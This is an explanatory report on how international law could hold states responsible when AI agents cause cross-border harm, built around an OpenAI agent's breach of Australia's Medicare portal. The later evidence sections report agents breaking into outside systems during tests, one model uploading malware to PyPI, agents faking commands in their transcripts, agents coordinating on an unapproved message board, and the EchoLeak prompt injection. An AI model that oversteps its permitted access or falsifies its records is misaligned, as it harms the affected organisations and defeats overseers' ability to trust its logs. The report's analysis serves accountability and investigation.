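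A state must exercise due diligence, or reasonable care. It must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm, but it does not have to succeed. The ICJ took this formula from its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide. In that case, the court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide, because the Bosnian Serb forces were not acting under its control, but that it had broken its duty to try to prevent it.

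In the climate opinion, the court explained that care requires a state to adopt appropriate laws and enforce them. The state should also take account of current science and international standards, assess risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. More capable states have to do more, and the standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. A government cannot decide for itself what counts as enough. Columbia Law School's commentary on the opinion emphasises that the court expects an objective assessment.

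### Does the duty cover software?

The smelter and mills cases and the climate opinion all concern the environment, and the ICJ has not ruled on whether the same duty applies to software. The argument for extending it is that the duty covers more than pollution. Most of the governments that took part in the climate case traced it to a more general principle against causing harm, which the ICJ had stated in *Corfu Channel*, a 1949 case about naval mines.

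Walton's *Duties Owed* (2017) proposes that a state should be liable whenever a cyber attack it sponsors causes serious harm across a border, even if nothing the state did was otherwise unlawful. The harm would have to exceed the minor nuisances that states normally tolerate. Walton's main example is the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which the US blamed on North Korea and which did not clearly break any established rule of international law. Because the proposal concerns state-sponsored attacks, it would have to be extended to cover an accident at a private company.

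It is unclear whether due diligence even binds states in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Scenario 07* calls the question controversial and notes that some governments describe due diligence as a voluntary norm. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a binding rule. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* (2024), academic initiatives have promoted the opposite view, that a general duty covers every type of activity, and have influenced governments' positions.

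International lawyers set up the Oxford Process, an academic initiative on cyber law, during the COVID-19 pandemic. More than 100 specialists signed each of its statements, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting Human Rights in the Age of AI*, and the group plans to address AI. In the first statement, in 2020, the signatories concluded that a state must take all feasible measures against cyber operations from its territory that it knows, or should know, will harm health-care facilities abroad. Statements like this may persuade governments, but customary law depends on what states do and accept as binding.

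Australia's cautious position is that a state should take reasonable steps if it knows of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to stop it. Strictly speaking, only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act, so this may not cover a company's agent. The Medicare breach was also over within about an hour, long before OpenAI noticed it, so the American government had nothing left to stop. Australia would have to argue for a broader duty than the one it has described, and other states could then hold Australia to it.

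Crewless ships are a closer comparison than factories. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the state where a ship is registered must exercise effective control over it, even if it is privately owned. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two(ish) Weeks in Review* (2026) summarises Cedric Pfeiler's argument that a state cannot properly supervise an autonomous ship without its operating data, which may be on servers in another country. Private contracts cannot override that country's data laws, so Pfeiler concludes that governments must make agreements with each other. Similar reasoning could apply to AI agents, but the duty to supervise ships comes from a treaty. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which the United States has signed but not ratified.

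A tribunal could reasonably extend the duty to software, because the principle in *Corfu Channel* is so general. But that would go further than many governments have so far accepted, and a losing state would have grounds to say that the judges had invented the rule.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue on different grounds that states already have a duty to regulate AI. They begin with the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. There is no scientific consensus on the probability, but they consider it generally agreed that the risk is above zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

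The paper then applies the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the potential harm is serious and may be irreversible. It treats this as a general principle of international law. Finally, it turns to the right to life in human rights treaties, which obliges governments to protect people from private threats as well as from their own officials. If that obligation includes precaution, the paper argues, states must protect people from grave but uncertain threats, and so must regulate AI developers now. It adds that the law has to step in because competition prevents any single company or country from slowing down alone.

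The status of the precautionary principle is a weak point because its exact legal contours are debated. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules and said that due diligence can require precautionary measures. On this view, precaution can make an existing duty more demanding, but it is doubtful that it can create a duty to regulate AI where none existed.

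The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges each state to protect the right to life of people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee has interpreted this to include some people abroad whose lives a state's activities directly and foreseeably affect, but the United States has long rejected applying the covenant outside its territory. An extinction threat would endanger Americans as well, so the US would owe the duty to its own population regardless. The disagreement would matter a great deal if the threat were to Australians alone.

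The argument also applies only to extinction. It relies on a potential harm so large that even a small chance of it justifies action, and a breach of a statistics portal poses no such harm. If an agent had disabled hospital systems and patients had died, Australia could invoke the right to life without mentioning extinction, but it would then face the disagreement over jurisdiction. Even a tribunal that accepted the whole argument would have to decide how much regulation is enough, and the precautionary principle gives little help with that.

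Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. That position is easier to defend than the claim that states already have a duty to regulate AI. The warnings could also be useful evidence in a due diligence case, because a government would find it hard to call a danger unforeseeable if its own leading companies had publicly described it.

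### The case against the United States

Australia's best claim over the Medicare breach would rest on due diligence. It would have to allege that:

- The duty to prevent significant harm abroad covers software as well as pollution.
- By June 2026 the US government knew, or should have known, that agents at American companies might break into foreign systems.
- The US failed to take reasonable precautions, such as requiring developers to keep agents under test off the live internet.
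- This failure led to significant harm in Australia.

The timing would help the United States. Hugging Face announced its breach in July, a month after the agent entered the Medicare portal. Van Benthem also mentions a German website that OpenAI agents hijacked in the spring and turned into a bulletin board for other agents, but Reuters reported this only in September. For evidence from before June, Australia would have to rely on general warnings about what agents might do.

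As for precautions, Australia could point out that President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and that California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024. International law treats a federal state as a single unit, so the US would answer for California's omissions. The US could reply that hacking was already a crime, and that in 2025 California passed a narrower law requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents. Neither law would have done much about this breach, since the hacking statute mostly requires intent and the Californian law concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A better reply would be that few other countries had stricter rules. Australia itself had no mandatory reporting of AI incidents in June 2026.

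The claim would probably fail anyway because the harm was too small. The agent took aggregate figures and some technical details, but the Trail Smelter tribunal required "serious consequence". If the agent had copied the medical records of millions of people, the harm would have been serious enough for most tribunals, provided they accepted damage to privacy as the right kind of harm.

Australia would have a stronger case over a similar breach in 2027, because the disclosures of 2026 have made the risk public and the US could no longer claim that it had no warning. A government that still did nothing would find it much harder to show reasonable care.

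States could also agree to be liable without fault. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state must pay for damage on the ground from objects launched from its territory, including those that private companies launch, even if no one was at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed the cost of the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. The ICJ probably would not create such a rule for AI on its own. In its climate opinion, it declined to apply the polluter-pays principle because states had not accepted that it applies between them without a treaty. With an AI treaty like the space convention, Australia would not have to prove what the US government knew or neglected to do, but only if the US joined.

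## Who must consent before an international body can hear the case?

An international tribunal can judge a state only with that state's agreement. Lawyers call this agreement consent, and states give it in a treaty, a declaration or a deal about a single case. A driver who injures a pedestrian in Sydney must answer to the local courts whether they like it or not, but no government has to answer to an international court by default. (Companies can consent too, through contracts or licences.)

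### Ways of giving consent

At the ICJ, both sides must be states. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, lists four ways in which a state can accept the court's jurisdiction:

- Two governments agree to send one particular dispute to the court.
- A government accepts a case after another state has filed it, as France did when Djibouti sued it in 2006.
- A government joins a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the court.
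- A government makes a general declaration, which covers legal disputes with any other state that has made one.

A general declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the broadest form of consent. Iceland made one in February 2026, bringing the total to 75 states (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). The United States withdrew its declaration in 1986, during Nicaragua's case over the contras, and neither China nor France has one. Most declarations contain reservations, which exclude certain disputes. Penny found at least one substantive reservation in 58 of the 74 declarations that existed before Iceland's. A respondent can invoke the claimant's reservations as well as its own.

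Canada has used reservations to keep particular disputes away from the ICJ. In 1970 it excluded disputes about coastal fishing and marine pollution while it was passing new laws on both. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told parliament that Canada would not litigate "vital issues where the law is either inadequate or non-existent". In 1994 it excluded disputes over its policing of fishing in part of the north-west Atlantic, two days before controversial new enforcement powers took effect. The next year Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued, and the ICJ held that it had no jurisdiction because of the reservation. A government that expected claims over its AI companies could make a similar reservation, also on the ground that the law is inadequate or non-existent.

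Some states have gone further. In June 2023 Iran made a narrow declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction and sued Canada the next day. Canada then excluded claims from states that had accepted jurisdiction less than 12 months earlier, and required six months' written notice of any claim. Since Canada can change its declaration with immediate effect, it could use the six months to withdraw its consent. Penny concludes that Canada now controls whether anyone can sue it this way, and that Britain's similar declaration of 2017 probably has no compulsory effect either. The UK government's *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court* nonetheless cites that declaration as evidence of Britain's support. Germany narrowed its declaration in October 2025 in response to Nicaragua's case over Gaza, according to *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt, 2026).

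Some treaties let one state bring a dispute without the other's further consent, while others require both to agree. Under the UN convention against racial discrimination, one side can take a dispute to the ICJ if negotiation and the treaty's own procedure fail, but the United States joined with a reservation that requires its specific consent in each case. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, governments can use arbitration or the ICJ only if both agree. The UN's newer cybercrime convention lets one side insist on arbitration or the ICJ unless the other has opted out, but the United States did not sign it in Hanoi in October 2025.

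The WTO is much stricter, because a government that joins accepts the dispute procedure for all the main agreements and cannot opt out. The United States, China, the EU and its member states, and the United Kingdom all belong, so each has agreed in advance to face claims from the others. They accepted this because membership also gave them access to one another's markets. An AI forum would probably need to offer a comparable reward for joining.

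In an investment treaty, each state makes a standing offer to arbitrate with investors from the other state. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim, so the host state's consent may be decades old by the time anyone uses it. Human rights treaties usually let a state accept the duties without accepting complaints. A state that ratifies the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights can face individual complaints only if it also joins an additional protocol. Complaints by one state against another need a separate declaration.

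| | United States | China | EU states | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General declaration at the ICJ | None since 1986 | None | 23 of 27, many with reservations | Yes, but with six months' notice of claims |
| WTO dispute procedure | Accepts | Accepts | Accept | Accepts |
| Investment treaties with arbitration | Dozens | About 100 | Many, mainly with non-EU countries | Dozens |
| Individual complaints to UN committees | Refuses | Refuses | All accept them under the civil and political rights covenant | Accepts them only under the conventions on women and on disability |
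| Complaints by other states under the covenant | Accepts | Has signed but not ratified the covenant | Most accept | Accepts |
| Regional human rights court | None | None | European Court of Human Rights | European Court of Human Rights |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signed only | Not signed | The EU has ratified | Signed only |

The two countries with the most powerful AI industries have therefore accepted the fewest of these procedures. Someone harmed by a British or German AI system has several places to complain, at least in theory, while someone harmed by an American or Chinese one has very few.

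### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, and governments outside Europe can join.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if all four ratified in December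 2026, it would not be in force until April 2027.

Australia helped negotiate the convention and may still sign it, but has not. China did not take part in the negotiations. It could join only after the convention is in force, by an invitation that all existing parties agree to.

If the convention were in force between Australia and the United States, Australia still could not force a ruling. Article 29 requires governments to try to settle disputes through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the governments in dispute must agree on any procedure, including taking the matter to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the member governments. A respondent could therefore avoid a decision by rejecting every proposal. Individuals have no international complaint procedure, but each government must provide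 remedies and independent oversight at home.

Governments' duties regarding private companies are also flexible. Each government must "address" the risks that companies create, but it can either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will rely on its AI Act, and its declaration mentions companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the European Union. It is unclear how far this would help an Australian injured by a system running in France.

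Article 3 excludes national defence altogether. A government also need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these must still comply with international law. According to the explanatory report, this exclusion depends on the activity, regardless of who carries it out. A private contractor's work for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the convention, while the same company's commercial use of the same model would still be covered. Without a tribunal, each government would in practice decide which activities are excluded.

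Another of the convention's exclusions is closer to the facts of the Medicare breach. It covers research on systems that a developer has not yet made available, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI was running its agent internally, but Australia could argue that giving it live internet access without the usual safeguards made such interference possible.

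### Can a person abroad complain?

Even a state that accepts complaints may not have to answer one from a victim in another country. Most human rights treaties protect people within a state's "jurisdiction", which here means the people whose rights the state must respect and protect, not a forum's power to hear a claim. People on the state's own territory normally qualify, but human rights bodies disagree about whether people elsewhere qualify when an activity on that territory harms them.

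The European Court of Human Rights took a narrow view of jurisdiction in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024). Six young people from Portugal complained that 33 European governments were doing too little about climate change. The court accepted that states ultimately control the public and private activities on their territory that produce greenhouse gases. But it held that the applicants were within the jurisdiction of Portugal alone, because the other states controlled neither the applicants nor the place where they lived. The applicants wanted the test to be whether a state controlled their interests, such as their health. The judges feared that this would make states answerable to people almost anywhere in the world, without any predictable limit. The court rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not tried the Portuguese courts.

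The same court had been more generous in *Wieder and Guarnieri* (2023). Joshua Wieder, in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, in Berlin, suspected that British intelligence had intercepted their communications. A British tribunal refused to examine their complaints because the two men were outside the country. The government argued that any interference with their privacy had happened abroad, where they were. The court disagreed, because the interception, searching and use of the messages took place in Britain. It compared this to searching a person's home while they are abroad, and found a violation of the right to privacy.

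The Inter-American Court of Human Rights uses a broader test. In a 2017 advisory opinion, requested by Colombia mainly because of threats to the Caribbean Sea, the court considered damage that starts in one state and violates rights in another. It said that victims come within the jurisdiction of the state of origin if there is a causal link between the activity there and their injury. It reasoned that the state has effective control over the activity and so can prevent the harm, even though it has no control over the victims. In its 2025 opinion on the climate emergency, the court called for a stricter standard of care against climate harm and said that states should let affected people outside their territory use their courts.

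The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the 2017 test in *Sacchi* (2021), in which sixteen children complained about emissions from Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The committee held that it had jurisdiction because each state had effective control over the sources of emissions on its territory and the harm to children abroad was reasonably foreseeable. But it declared the complaints inadmissible because the children had not used the courts of the five countries, which they had argued would be too slow and expensive.

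Suppose a British company's AI agent shut down a hospital's computers in Melbourne, and patients died. Under *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court would probably reject a complaint from their families, because Britain controlled neither the hospital nor the patients. If the agent had instead copied patients' records to a server in London, *Wieder* would give the patients a better argument, because their data would have been read and used in Britain. They would still have to persuade the court to extend that reasoning from an intelligence agency to a private company that the government had failed to regulate. Under the Inter-American test, both groups could complain if they showed causation.

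The Inter-American reasoning fits AI best. A government doesn't need control over people in Melbourne to order a developer to test its agents offline or keep records of what they do. It would be odd for the families' rights to depend on whether the agent had copied files to London before it shut down the hospital.

The European Court's worry about limits applies to AI, since a single model may have users in nearly every country. However, investigators may be able to trace a hospital shutdown to one developer and one run of an agent, whereas they could never trace a heatwave to one country's emissions. Requiring a causal link would therefore exclude many more claims than it does in climate cases. It would be less effective at limiting claims about diffuse harms, such as the effect of AI-generated propaganda on an election. The test would also need adjusting for models that anyone can download,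 because the developer's government may have little control over how people use them after release. The state where a particular copy runs may be the better respondent.

The Inter-American test has less legal weight than the European cases because it rests mainly on advisory opinions and a complaint that the UN committee turned away. Under it, the families would also face the problem that defeated the children in *Sacchi*, since they would normally have to sue in the country that hosts the developer before complaining internationally.

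### National security

Governments often refuse to let outsiders judge their security decisions, and they increasingly treat AI as a security matter. WTO law has the most developed answer. Under Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on goods, a member may take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall into a listed category, such as measures taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The WTO's agreement on services, which would cover many AI products, has a similar exception.

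In 2016 Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to reach Central Asia. Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine the matter because Russia was protecting its security. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that panels could not review such decisions. In 2019 the panel ruled that it did have jurisdiction. It held that whether an emergency exists is an objective question, and that an emergency means something like armed conflict or a serious crisis in or around a state. Governments can largely define their own security interests, but they must do so in good faith, and their measures must have some plausible connection to those interests. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more a government has to explain. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine since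 2014 plainly met the test.

The United States lost when its own measures were challenged. In 2018 it imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports were weakening industries vital to national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained, and in December 2022 WTO panels found that a worldwide surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations. The American government said that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear cases. This "appeal into the void", as lawyers call it, stopped the rulings from taking effect.

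An AI forum that followed the transit panel would ask whether the system was serving a security purpose, so a government that sells AI to its armed forces could not automatically shield its whole AI industry. OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending when it entered the Medicare portal, so a security defence would be hard to sustain. If the American view prevailed, however, the United States could end the case by invoking security, whatever the agent had been doing.

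The Council of Europe's exclusion is wider than the WTO's because it requires no emergency. A narrower exclusion would make an AI forum more useful, but fewer governments with large AI industries would join. A workable compromise might exclude military and intelligence operations by name and let the forum decide whether a disputed activity qualifies. Judging by the steel cases, the United States might reject even this.

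### Australia's options against the United States

Australia has accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in a general declaration, but it cannot use that declaration against the United States, which no longer has one of its own. The Budapest Convention requires both countries to agree before any case, and the AI convention binds neither of them. The United States could still consent to a single case over the Medicare breach, much as Canada agreed to arbitrate the Trail Smelter dispute. But the United States would have little reason to consent unless Australia offered something in return or refusing would lead to a larger dispute.

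The WTO would have jurisdiction because both countries are members, but Australia would have no grounds for a complaint, since WTO rules do not require governments to supervise software developers. The 2005 free trade agreement between Australia and the United States has its own panels for disputes between the two governments, but Australia would face the same difficulty there. The agreement does not provide for investor-state arbitration, and Services Australia could not use it anyway, because it is a government agency with no investment in the United States to protect.

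Individual Australians cannot take a complaint against the United States to any UN committee, but they may be able to petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which screens cases for the Inter-American Court. The commission can examine petitions against any member of the Organization of American States, and it applies a 1948 declaration of rights to members, such as the United States, that have not joined the regional human rights convention. Petitioners need not be American citizens, and the commission has heard complaints from foreign detainees at Guantánamo Bay. Patients whose records an American agent had copied could argue that the United States had failed to protect their private lives. They would first have to try the American courts, and the American government regards the commission's recommendations as non-binding. The June breach gave no patient grounds for such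 a petition.

The remaining procedure for a government is Article 41 of the civil and political rights covenant, under which one state can complain about another to the UN Human Rights Committee. Both countries have accepted it, the United States when it ratified the covenant in 1992 and Australia in 1993. Australia would begin by writing to the American government, which would have three months to reply. If they had not resolved the matter within six months, either could refer it to the committee. Victims would normally have to exhaust American remedies before the committee could take up the matter. The committee would then hold closed meetings and try to help the two governments reach a settlement.

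No state has ever used this procedure, and it would be a poor way to get a ruling. If the two sides fail to settle, the committee reports the facts and attaches their arguments, but does not decide who is right. A conciliation commission can then offer its views, but only if both governments agree to appoint one. The nearest precedent is under the convention against racial discrimination, where complaints between states need no special declaration. Qatar complained about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2018, and Palestine complained about Israel.

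Australia would also have a weak case, because it would have to rely on the covenant's right to privacy and the portal held only aggregate figures. That right, like the right to life, covers threats from companies too. The case would be very different if patients' records had been breached. Medicare manages health and medical data for more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). The United States would repeat its view that the covenant does not apply abroad, and the committee could not impose an answer. But the procedure would require it to give Australia a written explanation, which is more than any other binding procedure offers.

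Australia could also ask the UN General Assembly to vote to request an advisory opinion from the ICJ. This does not require the consent of any particular state, and the United States has no veto in the Assembly. The court may decline if the real purpose is to settle a dispute between two states without the consent of one of them. It rejected that objection from Britain in its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands. A general question, such as whether a state's duty to prevent harm abroad covers AI systems that private companies run on its territory, would be safer than one about OpenAI. An answer would not recover Services Australia's costs, but it could settle much of the uncertainty about due diligence. The court took a little over two years to answer the Assembly's question about climate change, after a long campaign by Vanuatu to win support for asking it.

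## What evidence would show that an AI system caused the harm?

Even if the United States agreed to a hearing, Australia would have to prove that the alleged breach caused its loss. The ICJ looks for a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", or link, between the wrongful act and the injury. It applied this test in its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide, and again in 2022, when it decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in the 1998–2003 war. According to the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*, the court added in 2022 that the necessary link may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury.

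Congo asked for more than $11 billion and received $325 million. The court refused to compensate damage to the Congolese economy as a whole, because Congo had not shown that Uganda's acts directly caused it. The court was more flexible where a link existed. A loss with several causes could still qualify, and Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that uncertainty about the exact harm did not prevent an award.

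Causation is harder to prove when a state is accused of failing to act. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to try to prevent the genocide, because it could not conclude that an attempt would have averted the killings. Similarly, a government might breach its duty of care by failing to require an AI precaution that could have prevented harm, but it would owe compensation only if the precaution would have prevented it.

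A claimant suing a state must also prove two causal links. The ICJ kept the same test in its 2025 climate opinion but split it into two elements, as a commentary from the University of Auckland explains. The first is whether science connects an event to climate change, and the second is how far the damage is due to a particular state. For AI, the claimant would have to show that the system caused the damage and that the state's failure to regulate allowed it. Most of the technical evidence concerns the first of these.

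Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, separates factual causation (whether the harm would have occurred without the conduct) from legal causation (whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). The distinction matters when an outsider hijacks an AI system. Marques argues that well-known methods of manipulating AI do not break the chain of causation, because whoever deploys the system should expect them, though an unprecedented method might.

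### Five things to prove

For an AI system, the factual part comes down to five questions.

| What the claimant must prove | Most useful evidence | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Which system acted | The victim's server logs, matched with the developer's records | The victim may see only an unfamiliar internet address |
| Which version it was | A stored copy of the model, its version number and a log of changes | The developer may have updated or retired it |
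| Whose instructions it had | Prompts, tool settings, and records of who assigned the task | Several people or agents may have contributed |
| What it did | Activity logs with the time of each action | Gaps, deletions or false entries |
| Whether proper safeguards would have prevented the harm | Tests with and without the safeguard, and internal safety reports | The tests may not match the real conditions |

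Victims can rarely identify the AI system that harmed them without help. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI when OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. When Anthropic discovered in July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests, the two it could reach had noticed nothing. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its own past runs.

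Naming the developer is not enough to identify the system that caused the harm, since one company may run several models at once. Investigators attributed about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to an unreleased research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. A claimant who tested only the public model would have missed the model behind most of the agents.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give the most detailed guide to the remaining evidence in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They recommend that developers keep a full activity log for each part of an agent, including the developer's and user's instructions, the web pages the agent read, its written reasoning, and the commands it issued. Investigators also need the exact model version, the settings at the time, the tools the agent could use, and a log of recent changes.

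Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant would leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices do not explain why the model followed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues conclude that outsiders would need the logs, the model's written reasoning and the details of Microsoft's defences to find the cause and check the fix.

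Change logs can narrow down the possible causes of a harm without showing which one was responsible. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had tested several changes that each looked beneficial, and could say only that in combination they "may have played a part" in the problem.

Instructions can be hard to trace. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, advises companies to record who delegated each task and whether the agent was using a particular person's permissions or its own identity. In the Hugging Face attack, agents assigned work to one another on a message board that no human had approved, so the original prompt would explain only part of what they did.

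The instructions given to an AI system may also be part of the cause. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its prompts told the models they had no internet access. They actually had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. To divide the blame between Anthropic and Irregular, a tribunal would need their correspondence as well as the logs.

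Internal safety reports mostly help to show what a company could have foreseen. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in the reports it publishes with new models, and a claimant could argue that this was a warning. Anthropic could reply that its pre-release testing had found nothing so severe, and that it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The parties would then dispute whether it should have tried one.

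### Missing and false records

Logs may disappear before anyone knows they matter. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI's security team had a record of the Medicare incident 54 days after it happened. If the agent had belonged to a customer whose logs the developer deleted after 30 days, there might have been no record left by then.

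The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, though these rules will take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually. The act also does not specify which details of tool use, memory or delegation the logs must contain.

A company can miss incidents even when its archive is complete. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The review used AI to search and overlooked a set of runs in which staff found a fourth incident in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) and found nothing else as serious. A tribunal should therefore ask how a company searched before accepting that it found nothing.

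AI agents may falsify the record of their actions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the Hugging Face attack, working from OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that more than 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot, though they could not rule out subtler ones.

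Most of the transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity, and none recorded the time of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct it. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping records in a form that nobody can alter undetected. The victim's logs are a valuable check because the developer does not control them and an agent may not be able to reach them.

### Three levels of model access

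Model access means what an outside examiner may see of an AI system. At the lowest level, the examiner sees only the system's answers, as a customer would. These can show that the system can do something and roughly how often it does so under test conditions, but not what it did on a particular occasion. The version that customers use may have safeguards that the version in the incident lacked, as in both the Medicare breach and Anthropic's tests.

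An examiner with access to records can read logs, version history and internal reports and, ideally, interview staff. Records can answer the first four questions in the table if they are complete and accurate. Wijk and colleagues worked mainly with this level of access. Over six days they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They established in considerable detail who took part and what happened, but they could not run the main model. They therefore could not test how it would have behaved under different instructions or with better safeguards.

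The investigators' independence was also limited. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. A tribunal's expert would face the same volume of material and should at least use an AI system from a different developer.

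The highest level of access gives the examiner the numerical parameters and internal activity that produce the model's answers. In its own investigation, Anthropic used one tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences and another that measures how closely the activity matches particular words. The first tool can produce false statements, and the second gives only scores for single words. The company considered the results meaningful mainly when the two agreed.

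Anthropic's investigation shows how much the conclusion can depend on the method. One of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July Anthropic accepted this at face value and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September it withdrew that assessment.

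Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. When researchers examined the model's internal workings, they found only weak support for the idea that its statements were more confident than its internal state.

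Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about evidence from the model's internal workings and from reruns. Anthropic had complete access to its own training process but found no single root cause there.

METR asks for more than either investigation offered to outsiders at the time. According to The Decoder, it wants independent investigators to run every model involved, read the full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also retrain models without certain data to see what changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. (Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.)

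Regular audits could also supply evidence from before an incident. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, with auditors relying less on the company's word at each level. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also caution that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. An audit done months before an incident would therefore be weak evidence of which safeguards were working at the time.

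For most claims, records and a working copy of the model involved would be more useful than access to the model's internal workings. A due diligence case depends on what precautions people took, which a tribunal can decide without knowing why the model chose one action over another. The internal workings would matter more if a developer argued that nobody could have predicted the behaviour, or if the claimant suspected that the model's written reasoning was misleading.

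### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

With ordinary software, an expert can often enter the same data and see the same fault. AI models usually build text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from a range of likely ones. An early difference can lead an agent to open another page or try another command, and the runs then diverge. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its incident, so a rerun could diverge at many points. Fixing the random choices makes a run easier to reproduce, but small differences in how computers process the calculations can still change the output.

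An example from Anthropic shows how reruns of a model could mislead a court. A research model attacked a company's systems, then stopped after identifying them as real. When researchers restarted it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. It may have stopped the first time only by chance. An expert who had only the reruns would probably have overestimated the damage the model did.

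Testing a newer version can make the earlier model look safer than it was. In a simulation based partly on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models did so about 30% of the time. A developer could truthfully present the later results and still mislead a tribunal about the earlier model.

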